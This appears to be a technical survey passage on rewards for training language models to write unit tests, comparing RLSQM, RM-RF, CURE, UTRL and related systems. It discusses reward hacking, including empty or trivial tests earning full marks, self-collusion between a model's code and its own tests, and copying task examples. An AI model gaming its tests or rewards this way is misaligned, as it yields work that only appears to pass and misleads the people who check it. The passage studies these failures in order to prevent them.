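In *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2023) rewarded properties that a program can check without running the test. They designed the method, Reinforcement Learning from Static Quality Metrics (RLSQM), to reduce "test smells", habits that make tests hard to understand or maintain, such as repeating the same assertion.

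They first had Codex, an early OpenAI code model, write 100 tests for each of about 62,000 C# methods. About 17% of the tests had invalid syntax, 31% contained no assertion and 37% never called the method they were meant to test. (One passage in the paper swaps the last two figures.) The two smells they chose to reduce were duplicate assertions, and conditional logic or exception handling inside a test. Both were much rarer, at about 2.3% each.

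A test with invalid syntax received a reward of −1. A valid test received one point for each rewarded property it had. The candidate properties were an assertion, a call to the method under test, a comment, a descriptive name, and the absence of either smell. Steenhoek and colleagues trained models on single properties and on combinations. The best overall model got points only for calling the method and for avoiding conditional logic and exception handling. Its results on methods from projects absent from training changed as follows:

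| Share of tests that | Codex before training | Best RLSQM model |
|---|---|---|
| contain an assertion | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| call the method under test | 72.9% | 90.8% |
| repeat an assertion | 2.77% | 0.55% |
| contain conditional logic or exception handling | 2.56% | 0.03% |

Almost all of its tests (99.6%) also had valid syntax. The share with assertions rose by 23 points, although the reward did not include assertions. Steenhoek and colleagues found a similar effect in their single-property runs, where the model rewarded for calls produced more assertions than the model rewarded for assertions. In their data, 34% of calls to the method under test occurred inside an assertion, so rewarding calls probably increased assertions too.

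The study did not measure fault detection, and it left compilation, passing rates and coverage to future work. An assertion that 2 + 2 equals 5 therefore received the same reward as a correct one. The experiment can show that the tests took a more conventional form, but not that they worked better.

Without careful validation, models could collapse during training into writing a narrow range of tests, such as tests with an empty body. An empty test has valid syntax and contains no duplicate assertions or conditional logic, so it gets full marks under a reward for avoiding either smell. To prevent this, Steenhoek and colleagues started from a model already fine-tuned on good tests. According to their appendix, they then kept the version with the best total across all the best practices and smells, including those outside its reward. In the main text, they instead describe stopping training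 based on the learned reward model's score, which would not reveal a generator that had learned to exploit that model.

Newer systems tend to run the tests against faulty programs. *MIST-RL* (2026) rewards each new test for rejecting mutants that earlier tests missed, and *TestSmith* rewards detecting synthetic bugs, on the grounds that coverage correlates only weakly with fault detection. With these rewards, a separate reward for including an assertion is largely unnecessary, because a test without one usually rejects a mutant only if the mutant crashes.

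### RM-RF and predicted results

Running a test suite against every mutant is slow. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with a model that reads the tests instead of executing them. Given a source file, its existing tests and one new test, the model predicts whether the enlarged suite will compile and run, whether line coverage will increase, and whether mutation score will increase. The largest model they tried made all its predictions in less than three hours, while building and executing everything took several days.

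The dataset contains 22,285 samples in Java, Python and Go, labelled by running the tests. About half are working tests written by a language model. The rest are mostly human-written tests, many of which other models had deliberately broken. The table gives the F1 score on each label for the best version of RM-RF, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 for perfect predictions. The validation samples come from repositories absent from training. The last three columns show results on a separate holdout set of recent code, with tests written by six other models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-3.1.

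| Label | Before fine-tuning | Validation | Holdout, Go | Holdout, Java | Holdout, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| compiles and runs | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| adds coverage | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| adds mutant kills | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Predicting added coverage was the easiest task on the validation set, but its scores dropped the most on the holdout set. A variant trained to predict the size of each coverage gain did better on the holdout set, scoring 0.57 to 0.68.

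Bruches and colleagues argue that the model can substitute for execution because it estimates the overall share of useful tests well. They count a test as useful if it runs correctly and adds coverage or mutant kills. For tests written by GPT-OSS-120B, the model estimated that 29% were useful, and execution found 30%. But the overall figures were close because errors in individual languages cancelled out. The model estimated 40% in Go, where execution found 56%, and 18% in Java, where execution found 2%. For tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall estimate was 27%, and execution found 8%.

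Their data also show a correlation of only 0.35 between adding coverage and adding mutant kills, so even marginal coverage, used as a reward, would be a weak guide to what a single test contributes to fault detection.

### A proxy for a proxy

Mutation score is already a proxy for real-fault detection, and a predicted mutation score would be a proxy for the mutation score. Suppose, for illustration, that predicted scores correlate at 0.8 with measured scores, and measured scores correlate at 0.8 with real-fault detection. If the predictor's errors are unrelated to real-fault detection, predicted scores correlate with real-fault detection at only 0.64.

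Training would probably widen the gap. A test earns an executed reward only if it runs a new line or rejects a mutant, but it can earn a predicted reward just by looking like a test that would. As the generator changes, its tests also become less like the samples the predictor was trained on, which is how learned reward models stopped tracking the gold score in the 2022 experiment. RM-RF's F1 score for coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.60 or less on the holdout set, even though the models that wrote those tests had not been trained to get high scores from RM-RF.

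Bruches and colleagues did not use RM-RF to train a generator, which they list as a limitation. Other researchers have trained on predictions of simpler metrics. Huang and colleagues describe TestCTRL, an earlier test generator, as optimising a learned coverage reward. For RLSQM, Steenhoek and colleagues trained a model to reproduce their static checker's scores instead of using the checker directly, because a model could later accommodate human feedback and score incomplete code. The model's validation error was close to zero, and the generator's improvements on unseen methods held up when scored with the checker itself, so using a learned reward did no visible harm. That result may not carry over to RM-RF, because it is much easier to tell from the text whether a test contains an assertion than whether it will reject another mutant. It would be safer to use RM-RF to discard unpromising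 tests before execution and still base the reward on running the rest.

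## Assertion accuracy as a reward: the CURE experiments

Assertion accuracy needs no predictor, but most systems that reward it combine it with something else. Huang and colleagues, for instance, give it a weight of 0.2 and mutation score a weight of 0.8. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes how UTRL, the system of Lee and colleagues, derives a validity reward and a discrimination reward from the same pass/fail results. *CURE* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful case for studying accuracy by itself, because it compares a reward that counts only accuracy with one based on a mathematical analysis of what a test contributes to choosing a correct program.

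### One model for code and tests

CURE trains a single language model to write both solutions and tests. From each programming task's description, the model writes 16 solutions and, in separate responses, 16 tests, each consisting of an input and the expected output. A sandbox runs every solution on every test and records 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure in a table with one row per solution and one column per test. The table also has columns for the ground-truth tests that come with each task in the training data. A solution counts as correct if it passes all of these ground-truth tests.

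This training doesn't use a reference solution. Liang and colleagues point out that the system still depends on reference material, because the ground-truth tests replace the reference solution used elsewhere.

In CURE, each solution earns one point per ground-truth test it passes. The model's own tests never affect the reward for its code, which rules out an exploit that Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, call self-collusion. A model rewarded whenever its code passed its own tests could write trivial tests and earn the reward without solving anything. Code-A1 prevents this by training separate models, with opposed rewards, to write the code and the tests.

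### What one test contributes

Suppose Best-of-N selection has to choose between one correct solution and one wrong one. Three probabilities decide which of the two ends up ahead:

- p_u is the probability that a generated test is valid, which is the expected assertion accuracy.
- p_01 is the probability that a wrong solution passes a valid test.
- p_00 is the probability that a wrong solution passes an invalid test.

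The first digit in a subscript stands for the solution and the second for the test, with 0 for wrong and 1 for correct. If each input has only one correct answer, a correct solution passes every correct test (p_11 = 1) and fails every wrong one (p_10 = 0).

On a single test, the correct solution gains a point on the wrong one if the test is valid and the wrong solution fails it. This happens with probability p_u(1 − p_01). It loses a point if the test is invalid and the wrong solution happens to agree with the mistake, which has probability (1 − p_u)p_00. Otherwise the two tie. The expected lead of the correct solution per test is therefore

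μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

Wang and colleagues prove that, for independent tests, the probability that the correct solution outscores the wrong one tends to 1 as the number of tests m grows if μ is positive, to 1/2 if μ is zero, and to 0 if μ is negative. Writing more tests therefore makes selection worse when μ is negative. When μ is positive, the probability is at least 1 − exp(−μ²m/8). This bound is loose. For μ = 0.46 and 16 tests it is only 34%, although the exact probability for the first case below is above 99%.

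Higher accuracy always raises μ if p_01 and p_00 stay where they are. But suppose training lifts accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9 because the model has learned to choose easier inputs, and wrong solutions now pass 50% of the valid tests instead of 30%. With p_00 at 0.1 throughout:

before: μ = 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.46

after: μ = 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.44

Accuracy has gone up by 20 points, and the average test has become slightly less useful. But μ is only an average, and the effect on choosing the correct solution depends on the number of tests. With one test, and ties broken at random, the chance of choosing the correct solution falls from 73% to 72%. With three independent tests, it rises from 90.0% to 90.5%, because a wrong solution hardly ever does better than the correct one on the more accurate tests. Giving up a little difficulty for accuracy can therefore help, but giving up too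 much does not. If all tests are valid but wrong solutions pass 90% of them, μ is 0.1, and the chance of choosing the correct solution with three tests is only 64%.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, use a slightly different margin for their own system, TCS. They start from the same first term, the probability that a test is valid and the wrong solution fails it, but subtract the share of tests that are invalid, including those the wrong solution also fails. In the example, that margin rises from 0.49 − 0.30 = 0.19 to 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, so by their measure the training helped. Their margin is a worst case because it also subtracts invalid tests that every candidate fails, which lower every candidate's score by one point and don't change the ranking.

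They are also more careful than CURE in calculating the margin for the wrong candidate that is hardest to catch, whereas p_01 is an average over wrong solutions. Best-of-N selection can fail if a single faulty program scores as well as the correct ones, and an average can hide that program. The independence assumption has a similar weakness. If no easy input triggers a program's fault, sixteen easy tests catch it no more often than one does.

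### The reward for each test

The appendix to *CURE* includes a test with this weakness, written by the trained 14-billion-parameter model. The task is to cut a list of numbers into three consecutive parts, add up the first element of each part, and return the smallest possible sum. The first part always begins with the first number, so the answer is that number plus the two smallest of the others. The model's test has the input [2, 3, 4, 1] and the correct expected output, 6. A wrong program that adds up the first three numbers returns 9 and fails, but one that adds up the three smallest numbers in the whole list returns 6 and passes. That second program also passes the model's other printed test for this task, which has the input [4, 1, 5, 2, 6] and the expected output 7.

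The table shows how two rewards would score five possible tests, given a hypothetical pool of two correct solutions and these two wrong ones. The accuracy-only reward, which Wang and colleagues used for comparison, is 1 if all the correct solutions pass the test and 0 otherwise. The first row is the example from the task description, the second is the model's test, and the rest are invented.

| Test (input → expected output) | Both correct solutions | Adds three smallest | Adds first three | Accuracy-only reward | CURE reward |
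|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 12] → 6 | pass | passes | passes | 1 | 0 |
| [2, 3, 4, 1] → 6 | pass | passes | fails | 1 | 1 |
| [9, 3, 1, 2] → 12 | pass | fails | fails | 1 | 2 |
| [9, 3, 1, 2] → 6 | fail | passes | fails | 0 | −1 |
| [9, 3, 1, 2] → 10 | fail | fails | fails | 0 | 0 |

CURE's reward follows from μ. For each column of the table, the pass/fail entries give an estimate of p_u (1 if every correct solution passes, 0 if not) and of how often wrong solutions pass. Wang and colleagues put these estimates into the formula for μ and multiply by the number of wrong solutions, which is the same for every test of a task. The result is simple:

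if every correct solution passes the test: reward = number of wrong solutions that fail it

if any correct solution fails the test: reward = −(number of wrong solutions that pass it)

(The formula as printed multiplies over all solutions, which would make the first case impossible in any pool with a wrong solution. The derivation only works if the product covers the correct ones.)

A test that every program passes gets the maximum accuracy-only reward. Under CURE it gets 0, the same as a test that every program fails, and neither test helps rank the programs. In a GRPO group of these five tests, the test in the first row would have an advantage, before any scaling, of +0.4 under the accuracy-only reward and −0.4 under CURE, so the accuracy-only reward makes such tests more frequent and CURE makes them rarer.

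The accuracy-only reward also cannot distinguish the last two rows, because both tests earn 0. The test that expects 6 for [9, 3, 1, 2] makes the same mistake as one of the wrong programs, so that program gains a point that the correct ones miss. The test that expects 10 gives no wrong program this advantage. CURE penalises only the test that expects 6.

A language model has to work out a test's expected output by reasoning, since it cannot run a correct program. It is more likely to get the output right for a short list than for a long one with awkward ties, but faulty programs are also more likely to handle the short list correctly. An accuracy reward therefore favours inputs that reveal few faults. CURE's prompt also favours such inputs, because it advises the model to start with an input it can handle reliably and to change the input if it is unsure of the output. The prompt also asks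 for tests that can tell correct code from incorrect code, but an accuracy-only reward does not reward the model for writing them.

CURE's reward also gives little information on some tasks. If all 16 solutions to a task are correct, every test earns 0 and the model learns nothing about testing from that task. If none is correct, the table contains no evidence about which tests are valid. The reward is therefore most informative on tasks of medium difficulty for the current model, and the set of such tasks changes as the model improves.

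### What happened when accuracy was the only reward

Wang and colleagues tested their design choices by comparing full CURE with three variants on LiveBench, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and 100 training steps per run. Full CURE did better than all three. The first variant trained the model only to write code. Its tests did not become more accurate, so it gained less from Best-of-N selection. The second replaced reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on samples that had earned a positive reward, which discards the information in the bad samples. The third differed from full CURE only in using the accuracy-only reward for tests.

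For the accuracy-only run, the paper gives the two error rates directly:

| After 100 steps | Accuracy-only reward | CURE reward |
|---|---|---|
| p_01 (wrong solution passes a valid test) | 42.2% | 36.5% |
| p_00 (wrong solution passes an invalid test) | 14.7% | 9.1% |

Both rates moved in the direction that the table of five tests predicts. The fully trained 14B model reached 73.3% test accuracy on LiveBench. If both runs had that accuracy, μ would be 0.38 with the accuracy-only error rates and 0.44 with CURE's. With the accuracy-only error rates, accuracy would have to be about 81% for μ to reach 0.44. A developer who watched only accuracy would therefore regard a model with those error rates and 80% accuracy as clearly better than one with CURE's error rates and 73% accuracy, although the two are about equally good at separating right from wrong programs.

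This is a single comparison between two trained versions of one model. It shows that accuracy training left the tests more permissive than the alternative did, but not that it made them more permissive than they were before training. The coder is also part of the trained model. If each run's tests were run against that run's own wrong solutions, p_01 also depends on the coder, because a better coder makes subtler mistakes that more tests miss. Bug-detection rate is subject to the same kind of scale drift.

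Two later systems support the reading that accuracy is to blame. One is Code-A1, where the test model's reward is a weighted sum of the tests' validity and their difficulty for the code model, with a weight α on validity. Wang, Yan and colleagues report that at α = 1, where only validity counts, the test model settled on trivial tests. The code model's programs passed these tests easily, which inflated its reward and left it little to learn from. In this run, both the accuracy of the tests and the pass rate of the code stopped being informative.

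Dropping accuracy from the reward was no better. At α = 0, the 1.5-billion-parameter test model reached a combined score (test accuracy times mutation score) of 3.94, compared with 7.14 at α = 0.5 and 3.63 before training. In another run, the model wrote only the inputs and a correct program filled in the expected outputs. Test accuracy over five tests fell to 11.2%, below the untrained model's 16.3%, so the model lost some of its ability to predict outputs when training no longer required it.

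TCS rewards accuracy only in its first stage, when a test earns 1 if the reference solution agrees with it and it does not copy an example from the task description. When about 75% of the tests meet that standard, near the point where the learning curve flattens, training switches to rewarding tests that the reference solution passes and a particular wrong program fails. Rewarding such counterexamples from the start gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost no reward for a long time, because it seldom wrote even a valid test. Xu and colleagues also found that training on the first stage alone, with the same computing budget, led to only modest gains from Best-of-N selection. They limit each response to one test, partly because they expect a reward based on the accuracy or number of tests in a suite to lead to reward hacking.

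The formula for μ gives a reason to start with accuracy. With the error rates of CURE's accuracy-only run, μ is negative whenever accuracy is below about 20%. The untrained 7B and 14B models had accuracies of 18.9% and 20.7% on Codeforces, their hardest benchmark. At that level, a model's tests may be no better than chance at choosing a solution, and almost any gain in accuracy is useful.

### Gains in accuracy and gains in selection

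The main CURE results come from training with the μ-based reward, in which accuracy is only one component. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 350 steps on about 4,500 contest problems. They also trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller model that writes out long chains of reasoning, for 50 steps. They changed this model's reward to favour shorter responses, and its test-writing responses fell to 64.8% of their previous average length.

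The CURE experiments evaluated the models on five benchmarks: MBPP (basic Python exercises), LiveBench, LiveCodeBench, CodeContests and Codeforces. Test accuracy means assertion accuracy, and code accuracy is the chance that a single solution is correct. Across the 7B and 14B models, test accuracy rose by an average of 37.8 points, Best-of-N accuracy by 9.0 and code accuracy by 5.3. The next table shows averages over the five benchmarks. Its last column, Best-of-N accuracy minus code accuracy, roughly measures how much using tests to select a solution improves on taking a single one.

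| Model | Test accuracy | Code accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy | Lead from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.3 → 60.0 | 30.2 → 34.5 | 36.5 → 45.8 | 6.3 → 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.2 → 82.9 | 35.8 → 42.1 | 45.2 → 53.8 | 9.4 → 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning) | 52.4 → 78.5 | 63.4 → 64.9 | 69.0 → 70.8 | 5.6 → 5.9 |

Better formatting explains little of the rise in accuracy, because only 9% of the 7B model's tests and 1% of the 14B model's were unreadable before training.

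The 4B model on LiveCodeBench is the most striking case. Its test accuracy rose from 50.9% to 86.8%, but its Best-of-N accuracy rose only from 80.0% to 80.6%, a difference of three problems out of 511. Wang and colleagues ran the Best-of-N evaluation only once per benchmark because of its cost. The large gain in test accuracy seemed to do little to help the tests select correct solutions.

At least three other explanations are partly consistent with the numbers. One is that the pool of candidates limits how much tests can help. Best-of-N accuracy cannot exceed the share of tasks for which at least one of the 16 solutions is correct. The 4B model was already right on 74.5% of single attempts, which suggests that it solves most of the problems nearly every time and some of them never. If, say, 83% of tasks had a correct candidate, perfect tests could have added only three points to the 80%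 achieved with the untrained tests. In that case, the downstream score has saturated and is only weak evidence for or against the tests.

A related explanation is that invalid tests do less harm than you would expect from their number. With p_00 around 0.1, most invalid tests reject all the candidates alike. At 50.9% accuracy, about eight of 16 tests are valid, and at 86.8%, about fourteen are. The extra six help little if the first eight already reject nearly everything that valid tests can reject. In that case, higher accuracy does mean more usable tests, but the benefit of each additional test for selection diminishes quickly.

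The third is that CURE trained the coder at the same time, which has the opposite effect and makes the tests look better than they are. Of the 9.0-point rise in Best-of-N accuracy for the 7B and 14B models, 5.3 points match the coder's improvement on single attempts, and 3.7 come from a larger lead of Best-of-N over single attempts. The coder's improvement also makes that lead harder to interpret. On LiveBench, the 14B model's test accuracy rose from 27.8% to 73.3%, while the lead shrank from 15.3 points to 12.7. Worse tests could have caused this, but so could a better coder. Selection helps most on problems the coder solves in a few of 16 attempts, and after training it may solve nearly every attempt at problems that used to be in that range. On Codeforces, where even the trained model solved just 12.1% of problems in one attempt, the lead grew from 5.2 points to 13.8.

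TCS, whose second stage rewards counterexamples, had similarly mixed results. Without public tests, its 7B model's gain from selection rose with training from 4.3 to 11.3 points on the TACO benchmark but fell from 14.5 to 11.8 on LiveCodeBench, where the untrained model's tests had already helped a great deal.

### Keeping the coder fixed

Wang and colleagues also isolated the tester's effect by using two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as coders. For each coder, they selected from 16 solutions using tests from either the GPT model itself or their trained 4B model, and compared the results. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

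| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini: one attempt | own tests | CURE tests | GPT-4.1-mini: one attempt | own tests | CURE tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 46.3 | 55.4 | 58.6 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 74.2 |
| MBPP | 80.1 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 88.4 | 88.2 | 89.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 44.3 | 50.7 | 56.8 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| CodeContests | 38.8 | 40.6 | 46.4 | 51.3 | 56.9 | 58.1 |
| Codeforces | 12.0 | 13.5 | 21.2 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 35.1 |

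The CURE tests were better in all ten comparisons, by an average of 5.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 1.8 for GPT-4.1-mini. On LiveCodeBench, the 4B model's own Best-of-N accuracy had hardly moved, but its tests gave GPT-4o-mini 6.1 points more than GPT-4o-mini's own tests did. The flat result therefore does not mean that the 4B model's tests were poor. The tests helped the weaker coder more, which fits the explanation that the 4B model's own pool of solutions left little room for improvement. But GPT-4.1-mini gained only 0.7 points on the same benchmark, and its own tests were probably better to begin with, so the comparison cannot show whether a limited pool or stronger competing tests kept the gain small.

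The 5.5 points are measured against GPT-4o-mini's tests rather than the tests Qwen3-4B wrote before training. If untrained Qwen3-4B was already the better tester, part of that difference has nothing to do with CURE. Wang and colleagues report that the trained model outperformed untrained Qwen3-4B as a tester at various numbers of solutions and tests, so training evidently improved the tests to some degree. This is enough to reject complete decoupling for the μ-based reward, but it doesn't show how much of the 26-point gain in accuracy was useful.

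Code-A1 reports the cleaner experiment, in which the tester before training and the tester after training selected from the solutions of the same 3B coder. Training had raised the tester's accuracy over five tests from 20.9% to 30.9%, and its combined accuracy and mutation score from 8.9 to 15.3. With the untrained coder, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 60.84% without selection, 65.13% with the old tester's selection and 65.82% with the new one's. With the trained coder, it was 67.45% with the old tester and 67.81% with the new one. Replacing the old tester with the new one raised accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points, while replacing the untrained coder with the trained one raised it by 2.0 to 2.3.

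The Code-A1 reward was half validity and half difficulty, so these results do not test an accuracy reward either. They do show that Best-of-N accuracy can be insensitive to improvements in the tests. Both components of the combined score improved, which leaves little reason to suspect trivial tests, but selection barely benefited. The small Best-of-N gain of CURE's 4B model on LiveCodeBench is therefore weak evidence that its extra accuracy did not reflect better tests. The error rates from the accuracy-only run are stronger evidence against accuracy as a reward, because p_01 and p_00 directly measure whether the tests let wrong programs through.

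## Bug-detection rate against a changing code generator: the UTRL experiments

CURE's error rates depend on the coder as well as the tests, because a better coder makes mistakes that are harder to catch. UTRL (Lee and colleagues, first posted in 2025 and revised in March 2026) uses this dependence in training. It starts from two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trains one to write tests and the other to write programs. The test generator earns reward when its tests reject the coder's programs, and the coder earns reward when its programs pass the tests. The bug-detection rate, which Lee and colleagues call the discrimination reward, therefore measures the tests against a coder that keeps changing.

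### The two reward terms

The test generator sees only the task description and writes 12 tests, with its reasoning before each one. The coder writes eight programs for the same task. Each suite then receives

reward = λ × discrimination + (1 − λ) × validity

Discrimination is the bug-detection rate on the eight programs, and validity is assertion accuracy with τ as the minimum denominator. Lee and colleagues set λ to 0.85 and τ to 12. The suite in their worked example has three valid tests out of five and a discrimination reward of 4/6 (0.667). Its validity is 3/12 (0.25), so it would earn 0.85 × 0.667 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.604.

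The minimum τ prevents the test generator from earning a higher reward by submitting only a test copied from the task description. Compare a suite of 12 tests, seven of them valid, with a single valid copied test. Without τ, validity adds 0.15 × 7/12 = 0.0875 to the full suite's reward and 0.15 to the copied test's. The full suite then earns more only if it rejects at least 7 percentage points more of the programs. This is harder when the coder is weak, because many of its programs probably fail the copied test too. With τ at 12, the copied test's validity adds only 0.0125, so the exploit no longer raises the reward. When Lee and colleagues trained a version without the minimum, its suites shrank to two or three basic tests copied from the task description.

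With these weights, one more rejected program out of eight adds 0.106 to the reward, and one more valid test out of 12 adds 0.0125. A hard test therefore has a higher expected reward than a trivial valid one if it has more than about a 1 in 10 chance of being valid and rejecting a program that the other tests miss. If it is invalid, the suite loses only 0.0125. UTRL therefore does little to discourage invalid tests that help a wrong program in Best-of-N selection, whereas CURE's reward penalises such tests directly.

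### A scale that moves with the coder

Since valid tests never reject correct programs, the discrimination reward is a product:

discrimination = share of sampled programs that are wrong × share of those that the tests catch

It cannot exceed the first factor. Suppose the coder's accuracy rises from 40% to 70% during training, while the tests' catch rate on wrong programs rises from 80% to 90%:

before: 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48

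after: 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27

The reward falls by almost half even though the tests have improved. These numbers are invented, and the split into two factors is inferred from the formula, not reported in the paper.

This drift does less harm to training than to monitoring. GRPO compares suites written for the same task. If they are all run on the same eight programs, a stronger coder lowers the whole group's scores, but the better suites still have positive advantages. The training signal disappears only when the coder gets every program right.

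### What happened over successive rounds

UTRL trained the test generator for 50 steps, then the coder for 330, then the test generator for another 170. The coder changed only between the test generator's two rounds, so discrimination rewards can be compared within a round but not between rounds.

In the first round, the discrimination reward rose by only about 0.02, to 0.626, before levelling off. After Lee and colleagues updated the coder, the same test generator scored 0.375. By the end of the second round, its score had risen to 0.447. The next table lists these values with Best-of-32 accuracy, which always uses candidates from the same untrained Qwen3-8B. The 13.8% comes from a separate 50-step run with the same λ.

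| Test generator | Opponent | Discrimination reward | Estimated catch rate on wrong programs | Best-of-32 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | original coder | about 0.61 | 66% | 9.8% |
| after round 1 | original coder | 0.626 | 68% | 13.8% |
| after round 1 | updated coder | 0.375 | 44% | 13.8% |
| after round 2 | updated coder | 0.447 | 53% | 14.9% |

The coder solved about 7.5% of the evaluation tasks in one attempt before training and 15.3% afterwards, so the highest possible discrimination reward fell from about 0.93 to 0.85. That accounts for only about 0.05 of the reward's 0.25 drop. The rest comes from subtler mistakes, since the same tests caught an estimated 68% of the old coder's wrong programs and 44% of the new coder's (the reward divided by the share of wrong programs). Correcting the reward for the coder's accuracy would therefore not make the two rounds comparable.

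Over the whole run, the discrimination reward fell from about 0.61 to 0.447, while Best-of-32 accuracy rose from 9.8% to 14.9%. Anyone using the reward to measure test quality would have concluded that training made the tests worse. In the first round, Best-of-32 accuracy rose by four percentage points while the reward hardly changed, probably because the discrimination reward ignores invalid tests but Best-of-N selection counts them. A test generator that writes fewer invalid tests can therefore improve selection without catching more incorrect programs.

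A third round brought no notable gain in the discrimination reward. Lee and colleagues suggest that a larger test generator could keep improving for more rounds. Their Best-of-N comparison covers only the first two rounds, so it is unclear whether the tests themselves had stopped improving.

*ATGen*, another adversarial system, shows how strongly such scores depend on which faulty programs are used. Its evaluation divides a fixed set of 911 faulty programs into three equal groups by how easily an untrained model exposed their faults. The same trained test generator wrote a correct test that exposed the fault for 51% of the easy programs, 39% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones.

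Code-A1 makes some allowance for the moving opponent inside the reward. Wang and colleagues keep a "Mistake Book" for each task, a store of tests that earlier programs failed, and compute the difficulty term as

difficulty = ½ × (pass rate on stored tests − pass rate on new tests + 1)

If a program passes 40% of the stored tests and 60% of the new ones, the term is 0.4. If a better coder raises both rates by 20 points, the term stays at 0.4, but a reward based only on the new tests would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. However, the store removes tests once the coder has learned to pass them, so the baseline also changes. Removing the Mistake Book lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter test generator's combined accuracy and mutation score only slightly, from 7.14 to 6.99. The coder's score on the HumanEval+ benchmark fell more, from 72.7% to 69.7%.

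### Scores outside the reward

Lee and colleagues decided when to stop training by computing the weighted reward on 1,000 held-out validation tasks, so they monitored training with the same metric they rewarded. They compared UTRL with other methods mainly on scores that were not part of the test generator's reward. The evaluation set has 945 contest problems from TACO, with an average of about 202 ground-truth tests per problem. Best-of-32 accuracy is the share of problems for which the selected program passes every ground-truth test. The "code score" gives partial credit for the share of tests it passes.

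| Tests written by | Qwen3-8B as coder | Qwen3-14B as coder |
|---|---|---|
| no selection, one attempt | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| untrained Qwen3-4B | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 11.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, UTRL | 14.9% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, UTRL | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| TACO's ground-truth tests | 20.3% | 24.2% |

Lee and colleagues report that UTRL gives an accuracy gain 3.1 times that of the untrained test generator. This is the average of 3.8 with the 8B coder (6.9 points against 1.8) and 2.4 with the 14B coder (6.6 against 2.7). UTRL's gain is larger by 5.1 and 3.9 points, respectively. A test generator more than three times as large added almost nothing, and the ground-truth tests remained 5 to 7 points ahead.

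The supervised baseline learned to reproduce 12 tests per problem, drawn at random from TACO's ground-truth tests. Another baseline sampled eight suites per problem from the untrained model, kept the one with the highest discrimination reward, and fine-tuned the model on it. With the 8B coder, this baseline scored 9.9%, almost the same as the untrained model. Filtering training data by discrimination reward, the metric that UTRL weights most heavily, therefore helped little, although this baseline also differs from UTRL in its training method.

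A second outside score, "unit test fidelity", measures how closely a generated suite's ranking of programs matches that of the ground-truth tests. Four models write 128 programs per problem, both suites score every program, and fidelity is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. It was 0.827 for the 14B test generator, higher than for GPT-4.1. The paper reports 0.794 for the 4B generator in one passage and 0.741 in another. Supervised training on reasoning and tests from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave 0.604.

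The gains carried over to LiveCodeBench, whose problems come from a different source. The 8B coder's Best-of-32 accuracy was 55.4% with tests from the untrained 4B model, 59.3% with tests from the same model after UTRL, and 58.3% with tests from GPT-4.1. Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with UTRL on 4,500 tasks, to match CURE's training. On TACO, the two coders reached accuracies of 14.1% and 15.9% with this model's tests, compared with 9.7% and 12.7% with CURE's.

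The last outside measure is how well a coder performs after training on the generated tests. The UTRL coder solved 15.3% of the TACO problems in one attempt, compared with 15.9% for a coder rewarded with the ground-truth tests. With GPT-4o's tests as the reward, accuracy levelled off below 12%. UTRL's tests seem nearly as good as the ground-truth tests for training a coder, but only after the reference solution has filtered them.

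To see what each reward term contributed, Lee and colleagues trained test generators for 50 steps with three values of λ. (One table caption swaps the two extremes.)

| λ | Share of valid tests | Best-of-32, Qwen3-4B as coder | Best-of-32, Qwen3-8B as coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (validity only) | 64.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| 0.85 | 57.2% | 13.7% | 13.8% |
| 1 (discrimination only) | 49.7% | 12.3% | 11.5% |

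The mixture did best by both measures of selection, and ranking the three runs by validity alone would have put them in the wrong order. The differences are small, however, and with the 8B coder the mixture led validity-only training by 0.7 points, or about seven of the 945 problems. Validity-only training gained 3.3 points over the untrained model, compared with 4.0 for the mixture, which supports the idea that most of the early improvement came from writing fewer invalid tests. This is weaker evidence against an accuracy reward than the CURE experiment, but the run was short, and the minimum τ had already blocked the easiest way to raise accuracy.

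### Attack rate against output accuracy

Validity and discrimination pull against each other because an input that exposes a subtle fault is often one whose correct output is hard to work out. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, measured this before the adversarial systems appeared. Their test generator, UTGen, sees a task description and one faulty program, and writes an input and its expected output. They compute three scores:

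- attack rate: the share of inputs on which the faulty program and the reference solution give different outputs;
- output accuracy: the share of tests whose expected output matches the reference solution's;
- joint rate: the share of tests that achieve both.

The attack rate is measured only on faulty programs, so correct samples do not limit it as they limit UTRL's discrimination reward. The rate still depends on how subtle the faults are. The hardest set in the study contains 170 faulty programs that each pass between 50% and 95% of the ground-truth tests.

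| Model | Procedure | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Joint rate |
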